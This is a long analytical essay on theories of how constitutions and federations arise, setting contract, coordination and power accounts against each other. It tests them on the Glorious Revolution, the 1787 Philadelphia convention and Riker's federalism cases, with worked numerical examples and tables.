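But an agency can survive while its founders lose what they wanted from it. Kenya's coffee board served the growers well under President Jomo Kenyatta, whose support came from the coffee-growing Central Province. After Kenyatta died, Daniel arap Moi, who came from the west of the country, left the board in place but sent auditors and prosecutors into it and the province's cooperatives, and moved their money to institutions that financed grain in the west.

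Veto points can also protect a constitution, since most constitutions make amendment difficult. But Moe's explanation of why agencies last assumes that everyone follows the constitution's rules for making and repealing laws, and Hardin was trying to explain why they do.

### Would the winners pay the losers?

The political Coase theorem implies that nobody should build the irrigation agency. B would lose more from it than A would gain, so B should be willing to pay A to drop the plan.

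| | A | B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No agency | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Agency | 6 | −10 | −4 |
| B pays A 7 to drop the plan | 7 | −7 | 0 |

Moe answers that such deals are usually too hard to arrange. Someone has to work out who would lose and how much, and, as with the villagers and their landlord, the promise to pay is hard to believe. The economists he criticises should agree, since they explain institutions by the high costs of making and enforcing bargains. The table also illustrates his point that even if the deal goes through, B is 7 worse off than before A proposed the agency, and A has collected 7 for making a threat.

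Suppose instead that the agency is worth 16 to A, for a net gain of 6. A could pay B 10 and keep 6, but A already has the votes, so it has no reason to pay. Moe's argument implies that losers should receive compensation mainly when the winners need their votes. The workplace safety agency fits this, since its opponents won concessions through a compromise.

### Did the losers accept the larger deal?

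Another defence is that B accepted the constitution as a whole. B loses 10 on irrigation, but it may gain 40 from having courts, roads and an army, and it may win other votes later. Similarly, business partners often agree to procedures for settling disputes, knowing that some decisions will go against them.

Moe replies that the partners joined voluntarily and can leave, while most people never agreed to their constitution, as Hardin also argued. He also objects that the merits of the constitution do not explain why the irrigation agency exists or why it is built as it is, which was the original question.

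Both replies seem right, but they do not refute the whole defence. If B is 30 better off with this government than with none, B has a good reason to acquiesce. That is only weak evidence that B consented, and it leaves open whether B could have had a government without the agency.

### Taking away the status quo

Whether B has gained or lost depends on what one compares its position with. Moe uses the example of a robber who says "your money or your life". Before the threat, the victim could keep both, and the robber took that option away. An economist could still call the robbery a voluntary exchange, since the victim gave up his money by choosing the better of the two options left. Moe calls removing an option in this way agenda control. He distinguishes it from a quieter form in which the powerful keep the existing arrangement by stopping anyone from putting a better one to a vote.

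The political scientist Lloyd Gruber (2000), in *Ruling the World*, found the same pattern in agreements between countries. Suppose countries P, Q and R trade with one another, and P and Q are considering a trade bloc.

| | P and Q, each | R |
|---|---|---|
| No bloc | 10 | 10 |
| Bloc without R | 12 | 6 |
| Bloc with R | 13 | 8 |

P and Q form the bloc. R joins because 8 is better than 6, though it would have preferred no bloc. Nobody forced R to sign, and it will not withdraw, because that would leave it with 6. Gruber calls this go-it-alone power, and it depends on P and Q being able to gain without R. If the bloc without R gave them only 9 each, they would not form it alone, and R could keep its 10 by refusing.

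One of Gruber's cases is the North American Free Trade Agreement of 1994. Gruber (1999), in *Power Politics and the Free Trade Bandwagon*, argues that the Mexican and Canadian governments both joined without being bullied, even though they intensely disliked the arrangement. Moe, in summarizing the case, instead counts Canada with the United States among those who drove the process.

Other accounts support Gruber better on Canada than on Mexico. Canada's free trade agreement with the United States took effect in January 1989. *The State, Global Economy and Domestic Politics* reports that in June 1990 the American and Mexican presidents announced that they would seek a separate agreement, which forced Canada to decide whether to take part. Cameron's *North American Free Trade, Public Goods, and Asymmetrical Bargaining* explains that Canadian politicians expected neither large economic benefits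 nor more influence from a three-way deal. But they could no longer keep the situation in which Canada had a free trade agreement with the United States and Mexico did not.

Mexico made its request after the Canadian deal, so Mexico may have partly feared being left out. But *No Turning Back*, a chapter in a 2007 book on North American integration, describes a Mexican government that wanted to lock in ambitious market reforms and was willing to give up the special treatment that developing countries usually ask for. A government with that aim may well have preferred the agreement to the old situation.

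Gruber's other case is European monetary cooperation. In Moe's summary, France and Germany went ahead, and Italy and Britain joined although they would have preferred no system. Gruber also noticed that newer international institutions mostly leave a lot of room to change the original terms, and asked whether unequal power and the prospect of new governments at home might explain this.

### Where Moe and Knight differ

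Moe credits Knight with the first systematic attempt to build power into the theory of institutions. But he objects that Knight wrote mostly about informal social rules and less about the state, and that Knight's bargainers nearly always divide a gain, so some get more than others but nobody loses.

If A and B are again dividing 10 units of revenue and each would get 4 alone, Nash's rule gives them 5 each. If A first destroys B's alternative, so that B would get 0 alone, the rule gives A 7 and B 3. B gains 3 by agreeing relative to its new breakdown value, but it is 1 worse off than if it had been left alone with its original 4. The usual bargaining calculation starts after A has done this damage, while Moe wants to start before it.

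Gruber (2004), in *Power politics and the institutionalization of international relations*, separates two sources of influence. Some parties get their way because they mind the existing situation least, as Knight's stronger bargainers do, while others can remove that situation. Knight's theory can account for the second kind by treating it as a way to lower the other side's breakdown value. His work with Ensminger on the Orma also describes clear losers, nomads who could no longer graze cattle where they used to. Moe's complaint therefore applies better to Knight's model than to his evidence.

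### The reply from theories of cooperation

Theorists of cooperation can say that their models already include power. In Stephen Krasner's work on telecommunications, for example, powerful countries had more influence over which of several beneficial agreements the rest adopted. Robert Powell describes bargaining as dividing the gains from acting together, and includes cases where countries redraw a border instead of fighting. A weak country that gives up a province to avoid a war gains in this sense, because it saves the cost of the war.

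Moe accepts that the existing mathematics can handle coercion, so the disagreement is mostly about what to compare an agreement with. He is right that comparing it only with the options left at the end misses what the weak country lost. But his own comparison requires estimating how people would have fared if nobody had taken away their earlier options, and the argument over Mexico shows how uncertain this can be. He also admits that some cases remain ambiguous. When a rich country pays a poor one to accept its troops, for example, both may be better off, while the rich country gets what it wants and neighbouring countries have fewer choices.

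Bates raises the different objection that coercion can leave even the people it binds better off. Under Kenyatta, most Kenyan farmers had to sell to a single licensed buyer. Many opposed competition, because a buyer who was sure of getting the crop was willing to lend against it. In the 1970s Kenya's coffee board took less than 10 per cent of export revenue and spent much of that on services for the industry. Uganda's board, with almost identical legal powers, took up to 60 per cent. Kenyatta's government depended on the coffee growers' votes, while Uganda's rulers spent the southern growers' money in the poor north, where they came from.

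## Where the accounts disagree, tested on England in 1689 and Philadelphia in 1787

The three accounts overlap a good deal. Ginsburg borrows the idea of acquiescence from Hardin, Buchanan starts from unequal strength, and Knight accepts that people follow many rules because they expect others to. But the accounts make different predictions on four points.

| | Contract (Buchanan, Ginsburg) | Coordination (Hardin) | Power (Knight, Moe) |
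|---|---|---|---|
| Who has to agree? | Every group that could block the deal | Nobody in particular, if officials and people go along | Only the winners |
| Do common needs or breakdown values set the terms? | Both: each party must gain, and bargaining divides the gain | Common needs, then whatever people come to expect | Breakdown values, and who can make the other side's worse |
| What happens to the rules when power shifts? | The parties renegotiate | Little, until an event changes expectations | The stronger side changes the rules or how they work, unless veto points stop it |
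| What does a founder who needs nobody write? | Nothing that binds him, since he gains nothing by promising | Anything that officials and people will go along with | Rules that suit him and bind everyone else |

Hobbes doubted that law could bind a sovereign at all, since a ruler who can repeal laws can free himself from them whenever he likes (Levinson 2011). England in 1689 and Philadelphia in 1787 are only indirect tests of this, because the founders in both places needed other people's money, soldiers or votes.

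### England: the king and his lenders

James II became king in 1685 and hoped to rule as an absolute monarch. By the summer of 1688 he had turned people of both parties and several churches against him, according to Merchants and Mechanics' *Economic Ideology and the Glorious Revolution* (2018). That November William of Orange, the Dutch leader and husband of James's daughter Mary, landed in the west of England with an army and English money. James fled to France. Early in 1689 an English parliament offered the throne to William and Mary and gave them a Declaration of Rights, which became the Bill of Rights later that year.

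In the best-known contract reading, *Constitutions and Commitment* (1989), the economic historian Douglass North and Weingast argue that earlier kings had been too powerful to borrow. In 1617 James I raised nearly £100,000 in London at 10 per cent for one year. He paid the interest, refused to repay the principal, and made the lenders renew the loan year after year. They got their money back in 1628.

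A king who wants to borrow again has a reason to repay, but war can remove that reason. Suppose defaulting would save him 100 now but lose him 15 a year, starting next year, because he could no longer get loans. If he values each year at 90 per cent of the one before, the later losses are worth 135 to him now, so he repays. If he values each year at only half the one before, because he may soon lose his throne in the war, the losses are worth 15, and he defaults.

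In North and Weingast's account, the king could not change the terms of a loan after 1688 without the consent of Parliament, where the lenders and other wealthy people had representatives. In return, Parliament gave the government enough tax revenue for William to fight a major war against France. North and Weingast think both sides then had reason to keep the bargain. William valued the revenue, and the fall of Charles I and James II had shown what could happen to a king who broke the rules.

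Government debt rose from about £1 million in 1688 (2 or 3 per cent of national income) to nearly £17 million in 1697 (about 40 per cent). The interest rate on long-term loans fell from 14 per cent in 1693 to between 6 and 8 per cent by the end of the decade, and to 3 per cent in the 1730s.

Moe objects to the usual lesson theorists draw from this story, that king and lenders limited the king's power for their mutual benefit. The kings may have gained in the long run, but they did not expect to, and only violence and revolution decided the outcome. Ordinary people had no part in the deal. North and Weingast's conclusion that the winners forced the new institutions on the Crown supports him.

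William did not want the limits either. He asked for the customs revenue for life, as earlier kings had received it, but Parliament granted it for six months, then another six months, then one year, four years and five years. Cox (2012), *Was the Glorious Revolution a Constitutional Watershed?*, calculated the share of income each monarch stood to lose if Parliament ended every grant it could, allowing for the delay before each grant ran out. The share was about 7 per cent for James II and about 69 per cent for William and Mary. William also resisted parliamentary control of new public debt until 1693, when he was desperate for war money and his customs grant was about to expire.

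This comes close to measuring Knight's breakdown value. Without a deal, William would have had much less than James, and he got worse terms. But the measure is not fully independent of the result, because the short grants were part of what Parliament had won. William's need for money to fight France is better evidence, because it did not result from concessions Parliament had won from him.

James had been trying to improve his own breakdown value. Pincus and Robinson's *What Really Happened During the Glorious Revolution?* describes his plan to fill the treasury from a centralised empire in America and India, with as little parliamentary oversight as possible. If the plan had worked, he could have refused Parliament's terms more easily.

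Parliament's position also had a weakness, because cutting off the money while troops were in the field might have lost the war. Cox thinks this is why Parliament came to aim its threats at the king's ministers, whom the king could replace with much less harm to the country.

### The people who were not asked

Hardin's reading, as Galligan and Versteeg summarize it, is that the English and Scottish people acquiesced in their parliaments' decision to invite William and Mary to the throne. Hume had said much the same in "Of the Original Contract". He wrote that a majority of seven hundred people had made the change for nearly ten million. He did not doubt that most of the ten million "acquiesced willingly", but said they had been given no choice.

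The collapse of James's army also fits Hardin's account. James had more soldiers than William, but he gave up without a major battle after several senior officers, including John Churchill, changed sides. Like the guards in Hume's example, his soldiers were useful to him only while each expected the rest to obey.

But not everyone William ruled acquiesced. He had to fight a war until 1691 to take control of Ireland, and part of the Scottish Highlands rose against him in 1689. Pincus and Robinson list failed rebellions in 1692, 1694, 1696, 1704, 1708 and 1722, and a civil war in 1715. Hardin's account describes most of England well, but Moe's is plainly better for Catholic Ireland.

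### How much of the settlement was new

Pincus and Robinson think North and Weingast are mistaken to treat 1689 as a change in the formal rules. The Declaration of Rights said only that parliaments ought to meet frequently, and a fourteenth-century statute had already called for one every year. Parliament had checked royal spending in the 1620s, 1640s and 1660s, and had abolished the king's special courts in 1641. Pincus and Robinson find only one clear innovation in the settlement, the ban on Catholic monarchs, and think it mattered little in the long run.

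Yet political practice changed greatly. Parliament met every year from 1689, for an average of 112 days, almost twice as long as under the previous two kings. Pincus and Robinson attribute this to a shift of power towards Parliament and then towards the Whigs, the party that dominated it and had its own economic programme. Trade had made England richer, and much of the new wealth belonged to Whig supporters.

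Cox accepts that many of the rules had precedents but thinks that Pincus and Robinson overlook some new ones. The Bill of Rights made it illegal for the Crown to collect a tax for longer than Parliament had granted it, or to keep a peacetime army without Parliament's consent. A king who planned to crush Parliament would now have to break the law early, which would give his opponents time to organise. Weingast recommends clear limits of this kind in his later theory.

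The critics also doubt the evidence from interest rates. English rates did not match the lowest on the Continent until about 1730, and several economic historians conclude that the revolution did little for the government's credit. Pincus and Robinson call the argument over rates a red herring. A lender who distrusts a king lends him less or refuses, rather than just charging him more, because a bigger debt makes default more tempting.

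The amounts borrowed are therefore better evidence, and they rose sharply. Cox finds no long-term debt backed by dedicated taxes before 1693, £1.2 million of it in 1695 and £29.6 million in 1715. This supports North and Weingast's claim that lenders trusted the new government more, even if their explanation is wrong.

When the Tories, the Whigs' rivals, took office in 1710, Whig financiers refused to lend to them and set off an international financial crisis. This fits the argument of *Credible commitment in early modern Europe* that extra veto points make a government's promises more believable only when party interests line up in certain ways.

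If the rules were mostly old, kings had accepted many of them before and then broken them, so agreement to the terms cannot be what made the difference in 1689. Parliament had become better able to enforce them, as Knight and Moe would expect. But the fall of James also showed everyone that Parliament could win, and Hardin and Weingast think public events of this sort change expectations. We cannot separate these two explanations in the English case, because power and expectations shifted together.

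Later history shows more clearly what happens when power shifts. North and Weingast say that the Crown and Parliament balanced each other for more than sixty years before the Crown declined. Constitutional practice changed with the balance of power, while much of the law stayed the same. No monarch has refused assent to a bill since 1708, for example, although the legal right to do so remains.

### Philadelphia: one market, two ways to share seats

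In 1787 the thirteen American states had a weak Congress under the Articles of Confederation. Each state had one vote, Congress could not levy taxes, and amendments needed every state's agreement. Twelve states sent delegates to a convention in Philadelphia, which met in private. Historians depend mostly on the notes James Madison took there. Rakove (2026), in *The Invention of American Constitutionalism*, considers them essential despite recent questions about their accuracy.

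Hardin's 1999 book interprets the Constitution as motivated centrally by commerce, according to the publisher's synopsis at Blackwell's. The states were as short of money as Congress, and some taxed goods that were passing through, according to Law & Liberty. Madison recalled that people compared New Jersey, which lay between the ports of Philadelphia and New York, to a cask tapped at both ends. Most merchants and many farmers would gain from a single market under one government.

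This explains well why so many people wanted a stronger national government. Marshall's *Empire or Liberty* emphasises that some also wanted one that foreign enemies would respect. But a single market was possible with several ways of sharing out seats, and the convention nearly broke up over which to choose. The dispute closely resembled the one between constitutions X and Y. Virginia proposed allocating seats in both chambers by population or wealth, while New Jersey and Delaware wanted to keep an equal vote for each state.

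The smaller states had a strong fallback, because without a new constitution they would keep their equal votes in Congress. Gunning Bedford of Delaware warned that they might look for a foreign ally if the larger states tried to go ahead without them. On 16 July the convention voted by five states to four, with Massachusetts divided, for a compromise that gave each state an equal vote in the Senate and based seats in the House of Representatives on population. The five states that voted for it had only about three-tenths of the American population in the census of 1790.

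According to Madison's notes, some delegates from the larger states met the next morning to discuss what to do. Several wanted to propose their own constitution to the country. Others preferred to give way, and the meeting ended without a plan. The larger states evidently cared more about forming a union than about winning on the Senate.

Knight's theory explains this better than a simple rule that the strong get their way, because Delaware had almost no power outside a union but was in a good position if the talks failed. Existing expectations also helped it. Before the convention opened, some Pennsylvanians had wanted to deny the small states an equal vote in the proceedings, but the Virginians talked them out of it because they feared a fatal quarrel. The convention therefore voted by state, as Congress did, and that rule produced the result of 16 July. This part of the story fits Hardin's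 account.

Slavery produced a similar bargain. The Constitution counted three-fifths of enslaved people when it allotted House seats and certain taxes among the states. William Davie of North Carolina told the convention that his state would never join if the fraction were any lower. The figure came from a failed 1783 proposal for sharing taxes, so the delegates already had a number to settle on.

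The three-fifths rule gave Virginia six extra House seats after the 1790 census. Virginia had about 455,000 free people and 293,000 enslaved people, while Pennsylvania had about 431,000 free people and fewer than 4,000 enslaved people. Congress gave each state one seat for every 33,000 people, counted by the three-fifths rule, so Virginia got 19 seats and Pennsylvania 13. If Congress had counted only free people at the same ratio, each state would have got 13.

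Enslaved people had no part in this bargain, and it gave their owners more power over national law. Another clause required the return of people who escaped to a different state. Enslaved people were outsiders in Moe's sense, and many were worse off than they would have been without the deal. Buchanan's theory, in which even the weaker party gains, does not account for them, because nobody needed to offer them anything. Nearly all women, and many poor men in most states, also had no vote on the Constitution, though it is much harder to say whether it left them worse off.

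### What the ratification votes show

The Philadelphia convention proposed that the Constitution take effect among the ratifying states once nine had approved it in special conventions. This procedure did not follow the amendment rule of the Articles of Confederation.

| State | Date | For | Against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delaware | December 1787 | 30 | 0 |
| Pennsylvania | December 1787 | 46 | 23 |
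| New Jersey | December 1787 | 38 | 0 |
| Georgia | January 1788 | 26 | 0 |
| Connecticut | January 1788 | 128 | 40 |
| Massachusetts | February 1788 | 187 | 168 |
| Maryland | April 1788 | 63 | 11 |
| South Carolina | May 1788 | 149 | 73 |
| New Hampshire | June 1788 | 57 | 47 |
| Virginia | June 1788 | 89 | 79 |
| New York | July 1788 | 30 | 27 |
| North Carolina | November 1789 | 194 | 77 |
| Rhode Island | May 1790 | 34 | 32 |

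The early ratification votes look like real consent. Delaware and New Jersey had fought for equal votes, got them in the Senate, and ratified unanimously. They could have refused and kept what they had.

Elsewhere the margins were narrow. Ten delegates in Massachusetts, six in Virginia or two in New York could have reversed their state's decision by switching sides. Historians disagree about how much the framers' and delegates' own economic interests decided their votes. One of them, Charles Beard, estimated that no more than about 160,000 people, or one in twenty of the population, voted on the question.

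The last states to vote were choosing whether to join a union that would exist without them. New Yorkers had elected 46 opponents of the Constitution and only 19 supporters to their convention, but while it was meeting, news came that New Hampshire and Virginia had ratified. Enough opponents then gave way for the Constitution to pass. Rhode Island voters rejected the Constitution by about ten to one in March 1788, in a popular vote that most supporters boycotted. The state did not ratify until May 1790, just after the new Senate passed a bill to cut off trade with it.

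Under the Articles, Rhode Island could have blocked the change by itself. The new rule let nine states put the Constitution into effect without the others, which gave them what Gruber calls go-it-alone power. Rhode Island could then only join the union or stay outside it, and it chose to join as the better option. Its delegates consented, but their consent is poor evidence that the state preferred the Constitution to the Articles.

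Hardin's theory describes very well how the Constitution's opponents, the Anti-Federalists, behaved after losing. Most of them acquiesced. Patrick Henry, who had led them in Virginia, said he would be "a peaceable citizen" and try to correct the system by constitutional means. Virginia's legislature, where he had great influence, then sent two Anti-Federalists to the first Senate. The Anti-Federalists were using the new rules within months of opposing them, which helped to make the rules normal.

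The Anti-Federalists also won concessions. Massachusetts ratified only after supporters of the Constitution agreed to recommend amendments, and four of the next five states also recommended amendments when they ratified. Congress proposed the amendments that became the Bill of Rights in 1789. Supporters had made concessions where they needed votes, as both Ginsburg and Moe would expect. Nobody knows how many Anti-Federalists would have accepted the Constitution without those concessions.

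Their worries went back to the English settlement. According to *From Country Party to Federalism*, they had inherited the arguments of English critics who opposed permanent public debt, a national bank and excise tax collectors. North and Weingast credit these same institutions with England's success. A lender and a taxpayer could disagree about whether the same institution met a common need.

### Which points the two foundings settle

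In both cases, the founders needed the consent of people who could withhold money, soldiers or ratification, and relied on acquiescence or force for everyone else. Ginsburg's combination of insiders who agree and outsiders who acquiesce fits best, but it needs Moe's point that insiders can impose heavy losses on outsiders.

Philadelphia supports the view that breakdown values, meaning what each side could expect if talks failed, explain a constitution's terms. The common interest in trade explains why the delegates kept negotiating, but it cannot explain equal Senate votes or the three-fifths clause. England provides weaker support for the same view, because the best measure of William's weakness includes concessions he had already made.

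The two cases differ in what happened when power shifted. England's working rules changed as the Crown weakened, whereas the equal Senate vote has survived enormous changes in the states' relative size. Hardin would attribute that survival to expectations and Moe to veto points, and the events of 1787 cannot show which explanation is right.

No founder in either case could impose a constitution without other people's cooperation. The framers came closest to doing so with enslaved people, whose labour owners could take by force and whose agreement the framers did not seek. The Constitution gave enslaved people no vote, counted them to increase their owners' representation, and barred Congress until 1808 from ending the import of more.

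## Military threat and the federal bargain: William Riker's theory and its tests

Hardin put commerce at the centre of the American founding. Riker accepted that commerce mattered but thought defence was the main reason for the union. Gunning Bedford touched on this concern when he warned the Philadelphia convention that the small states might look for a foreign ally. The first nine *Federalist* papers, though written to win ratification, also deal mainly with war, foreign affairs and internal security. In *Federalism: Origin, Operation, Significance* (1964), Riker argued that every federation began with a similar bargain.

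Riker called federalism "the main alternative to empire" as a way of bringing large areas under one government (quoted at the start of chapter 1 of *Designing Federalism*, Filippov, Ordeshook and Shvetsova 2004). By his definition, a federation has two levels of government that rule the same land and people. Each level is autonomous in at least one area of action and has some guarantee that it will keep that autonomy.

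### Two conditions

Riker argued that a federation forms only if two conditions are met. First, the politicians who offer it must want to extend the territory they control without conquest, usually to meet a military or diplomatic threat or to prepare for aggression of their own. Second, the politicians who accept it must be willing to give up some independence in return for protection from a threat or a share in the gains from the aggression.

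Suppose a large state, L, could draw revenue and soldiers worth 10 from a small neighbour, S. L would have to bear the cost of conquering S, plus a cost of 3 to govern it against its will. In a federation, S would contribute 5 and L would avoid both costs. S values full independence at 10 and membership at 7, so it refuses to join if nobody threatens it. If S thinks a third country has a 40 per cent chance of conquering it and leaving it with nothing, independence is worth only 6 on average, and S joins.

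This assumes that L would leave S alone if it refused, which depends on how much a conquest would cost.

| Cost to L of conquering S | L's net gain from conquest | What L does | What S can choose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | −1 | Offers a federation | Join or stay out |
| 5 | 2 | Offers a federation, and invades if S refuses | Join or be conquered |
| 1 | 6 | Invades | Nothing |

In the middle row S joins even if no third country threatens it, and L could demand more than 5. An observer could not tell this case from the one above it by the signed treaty alone. Bednar (2007), in *An Identity-Based Theory of Federalism*, restates Riker's theory in a way that fits the top row. In her version, both states fear an outsider more than each other, and the strong one is not quite strong enough to overawe the weak one.

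### Eighteen federations and nine failures

Riker checked his conditions against 18 federations that existed when he wrote and nine that had failed. Wikisum's *Riker*, on his 1975 restatement of the theory, reports that he found both conditions in every federation formed since 1787. He also found that the United States already existed as a successful example and that the members had usually belonged together before, often in the same empire. He did not count either feature as necessary, since the United States had formed without an example to copy and nobody had explained why earlier association should be needed. The Center for the Study of Federalism's *Riker, William H* attributes to him the weaker claim that most federations began with territorial ambition and a military threat or opportunity.

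Canada fits the theory well. New Brunswick's voters rejected union with the other British colonies at an election in 1865. In April 1866 armed Fenians, Irish nationalists based in the United States, gathered on the border, and in June voters elected a government that favoured union. British pressure and campaign money from the Canadian side also helped the pro-union side.

Riker attributed the failure of some federations to the absence of his conditions. According to Wikisum, he thought politicians had wasted their energy on the West Indian federation, which lasted from 1958 to 1962, and on bringing Singapore into Malaysia. The West Indies are a reasonable example, since Jamaica faced no enemy and left after a referendum. Singapore is a poor example because Indonesia was waging an undeclared war on Malaysia at the time, and its agents bombed an office building in Singapore in March 1965,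 five months before Singapore and Malaysia separated. This does not refute Riker, who called a threat necessary but not sufficient. However, a lack of danger cannot explain why the union failed.

Nigeria is a more damaging case for Riker's theory. Riker named the expansionist ambitions of Ghana and its leader, Kwame Nkrumah, as the main outside threat behind the federation of 1954. Babalola (2013), in *The origins of Nigerian federalism*, finds this explanation inadequate because it neglects the forces that were uniting and dividing Nigerians. Ghana's position in 1954 also counts against it. Ghana was still the Gold Coast, a British colony like Nigeria, with no army under its own command, and French-ruled territory lay between the two.

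Nigerians had more reason to fear one another. In 1953, after a quarrel over the date of self-government, northern leaders demanded something close to separation, and riots in the northern city of Kano killed dozens of people. The political scientist Antony Birch, who compared Nigeria with East Africa and Malaysia, proposed that Riker add internal threats to his conditions, and Riker did so in 1975.

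The change lets the theory account for Nigeria but makes it very hard to refute. The political theorist Preston King objected that if states may federate out of fear of outsiders or out of fear of each other, almost any fear fits the theory. Rufus Davis thought security worries were present in every union of states, so saying that federations had them was a truism.

The strength of Riker's evidence therefore depends on how common such threats are. If nine in ten groups of neighbouring states face one, whether or not they federate, there is about a 15 per cent chance that all 18 federations would have faced one by coincidence. If only half do, the chance is about one in 260,000. A survey of federations alone cannot establish the proportion, because it leaves out neighbouring states that faced a threat but never federated.

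### Why not an alliance?

Many of those neighbours formed alliances. In *Alliances Versus Federations* (1994), Emerson Niou and Peter Ordeshook ask why a threat leads some states to merge and others only to promise help. Their model gives each state an economy and an army. States value economic resources for their own sake, but value military strength only for resisting or making threats. They can convert one into the other at a cost. An alliance has to be self-enforcing, while a federation has a central authority that can make its members contribute.

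A much simpler game shows why this might matter. Two states, each with an economy worth 10, face a stronger enemy, and each can spend 4 on troops. If both do, the enemy stays away. If only one does, the pair has a 70 per cent chance of surviving, and if neither does, the chance is 50 per cent. States that are defeated lose everything.

| | State 2 arms | State 2 does not arm |
|---|---|---|
| **State 1 arms** | each gets 6 | State 1 gets 4.2, State 2 gets 7 |
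| **State 1 does not arm** | State 1 gets 7, State 2 gets 4.2 | each gets 5 |

The two states face a prisoner's dilemma, so neither will keep a promise to arm, and each ends up with 5. A federal government could tax each state 4 and raise the army itself, which would leave each with 6. Each state gains by federating if it values the independence it loses at less than 1.

In Niou and Ordeshook's more general version of the rule, states federate if two conditions hold. First, either no stable set of alliances exists, or one exists but everyone would prefer an arrangement that would not hold without enforcement. Second, each state's gain from federating, compared with what it could secure for itself whatever the others did, exceeds its loss of sovereignty. If the two states in the table expected to face the same enemy year after year, they might keep their promises as the two clans in the valley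 did, and would then not need a federation.

This improves on Riker because it explains why threats often produce no federation. But Niou and Ordeshook assume the rule in their model, so it still needs testing against history. The central authority also raises Hardin's question to the contract theorists about who makes it keep its side. Filippov and colleagues, including Ordeshook, later wrote that clauses dividing power between levels of government cannot guarantee their own enforcement. Federating also does not always give the centre control of the soldiers. The United States, for example, relied largely on state militias until the mid-nineteenth century.

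Europe offers a partial test. Wikisum reports that Riker expected the European Economic Community, the forerunner of the European Union, not to become a federal union unless a significant threat appeared. It calls this "flat wrong" because European integration went furthest after the Soviet threat had gone, but that seems too harsh. The European Union has a common currency but no army, and Filippov and colleagues did not think monetary union made it a fully formed federation. When Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, Finland and Sweden, already members of the European Union, sought protection by joining NATO, which is an alliance rather than a federation.

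### Federations made from above

Riker's theory assumes that separate governments already exist and can accept or refuse a federal bargain. In *Federalism and Democracy*, Stepan (1999) calls the result "coming-together" federalism and gives the United States, Switzerland and Australia as examples. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds Canada, and notes that members usually design such federations to restrain the centre.

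India, Belgium and Spain took another route. They had strongly centralised governments, whose leaders decided that they could keep a divided country together as a democracy only by giving power to its regions. Stepan calls this "holding-together" federalism. B. R. Ambedkar, who chaired the committee that drafted India's constitution, told the constituent assembly that the federation did not result from an agreement among its units. Those units had much less prior sovereignty than the American states, and therefore much less bargaining power.

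India faced a hostile Pakistan in 1948, so the threat that Riker's theory requires was there, but the bargain was missing. By the time Ambedkar presented the draft constitution that November, India had absorbed nearly all of the 568 princely states, whose rulers had kept some autonomy under the British. Stepan describes their absorption as somewhat reluctant and occasionally coerced. In September the Indian army had invaded Hyderabad, one of the largest, whose ruler had tried to stay independent.

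Stepan's remaining type is "putting-together" federalism, in which an undemocratic power creates a multinational state by force. Riker counted the Soviet Union as a federal bargain. Stepan calls this a distortion of history, because the Red Army had conquered Georgia, Azerbaijan and Armenia, which had all been independent. In Azerbaijan, the former prime minister and the former head of the army were executed a week after they accepted the "bargain". Riker himself thought that a single disciplined party could make federal divisions "quite meaningless", and the notes on his 1975 chapter give the Soviet Union as an example. If so, it is hard to see what the republics received in exchange for their independence.

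If bargaining power shapes federations, members that existed before the federation should get better terms than members the centre created. One such term is a member's share of seats in the upper chamber. Stepan measures how unequally each country divides these seats, on a scale from 0, where seats exactly follow population, to 1, where one member has them all.

| Country | Government before federation | Inequality of seats in the upper chamber |
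|---|---|---|
| Belgium | One central government | close to 0 |
| India | One central government, with princely states absorbed | 0.10 |
| Spain | One central government | 0.31 |
| United States | Thirteen separate states | almost 0.50 |
| Brazil | One central monarchy | 0.52 |

The first four countries fit the prediction. India's central government could even create new states when it needed them, and between 1962 and 1987 it set up six in the north-east, partly to calm separatist violence. These states held barely 1 per cent of the population, but under the American rule of equal votes for each state they would have received a quarter of the upper chamber's votes, which the other states would never have allowed.

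Brazil does not fit, because it was a centralised monarchy until 1889 yet gives every state the same number of senators. The republic's founders borrowed heavily from the American constitution, so a country can copy the terms of a bargain without having made one itself.

### Germany and Italy

Germany and Italy each unified between 1859 and 1871 around one ambitious state with an army, but Germany became a federation and Italy a centralised kingdom. The political scientist Daniel Ziblatt compares them in *Structuring the State* (2006).

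Prussia, with about 60 per cent of the new Germany's population, built a federation, even though it was able to coerce the other German states both in the war of 1866 and in the negotiations that followed. Piedmont, the kingdom that led Italian unification, had about a fifth of Italy's population and built a centralised state. These outcomes are the opposite of what we would expect if strong states annexed their neighbours and weaker ones had to bargain.

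Ziblatt's explanation is that the other German states could govern themselves. Bavaria, Baden and Württemberg had had constitutions and parliaments for half a century, and their officials could collect taxes and keep order, so Prussia could leave that work to them. In the 1850s, by contrast, Piedmont was the only Italian state with a constitution and a parliament. Some of its leaders were open to a looser union, but they found few governments elsewhere in Italy to which they could safely hand power, and the southern kingdom collapsed within months in 1860.

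In the example of L and S, L gains 6 by invading S when conquest costs 1. If S has a capable government that could hand over 7 instead of 5, L does better by federating, even though it could easily win a war. If S's government is so weak that it could deliver only 1, L annexes S even when conquest costs 5, because it still gains 2.

Ziblatt's argument is a strong correction to Riker, who looked at what founders feared and paid little attention to what the member states could do. But capacity alone did not protect every state from annexation. In 1866 Prussia annexed Hanover, which had a working government, along with Hesse-Kassel, Nassau and the city of Frankfurt. The southern states were harder to take, because the peace treaty of 1866 recognised their independence and France and Austria were watching Prussia.

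Those southern states joined in November 1870, in the middle of a war against France, as Riker's theory would predict. They got good terms. Bavaria kept its own railways and postal service, and command of its army in peacetime. Prussia took only 17 of the 58 votes in the federal council. Any 14 votes could block a constitutional amendment, and Bavaria, Württemberg and Saxony had exactly 14 between them. Otto von Bismarck, Prussia's chief minister, also secretly paid the king of Bavaria, who had agreed to invite the Prussian king to become emperor. The money came from the fortune Prussia had confiscated from the king of Hanover.

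### The bargain without the threat

Mikhail Filippov has defended Riker while giving up the military threat, the most criticised part of the theory. He argues that scholars who rejected it also dismissed the rest of the theory, and so overlooked Riker's real innovation, which was to explain a constitution by the choices of individual politicians. Volden (2004), in *Origin, Operation, and Significance*, likewise credits Riker with bringing testable generalisations to the study of federalism, but notes that Riker came to think federalism had little effect on policy.

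Filippov's defence is fair, but without the military threat, the claim that politicians strike bargains no longer predicts when federations will form. The two sides of the bargain can also be hard to tell apart, because the same people often belong to both. Madison, who did as much as anyone to offer the American states a national government, had recently served in Virginia's legislature.

The claim is still useful because it draws attention to who could have refused and what would have happened to them. By that test, the contract account fits Bavaria, New Brunswick in 1866 and Delaware, which all had a tolerable alternative and got something for joining. Moe's account fits Hanover, Hyderabad and Georgia. Outside threats occur in both groups, so they help explain when states unite but do not show whether the members agreed.

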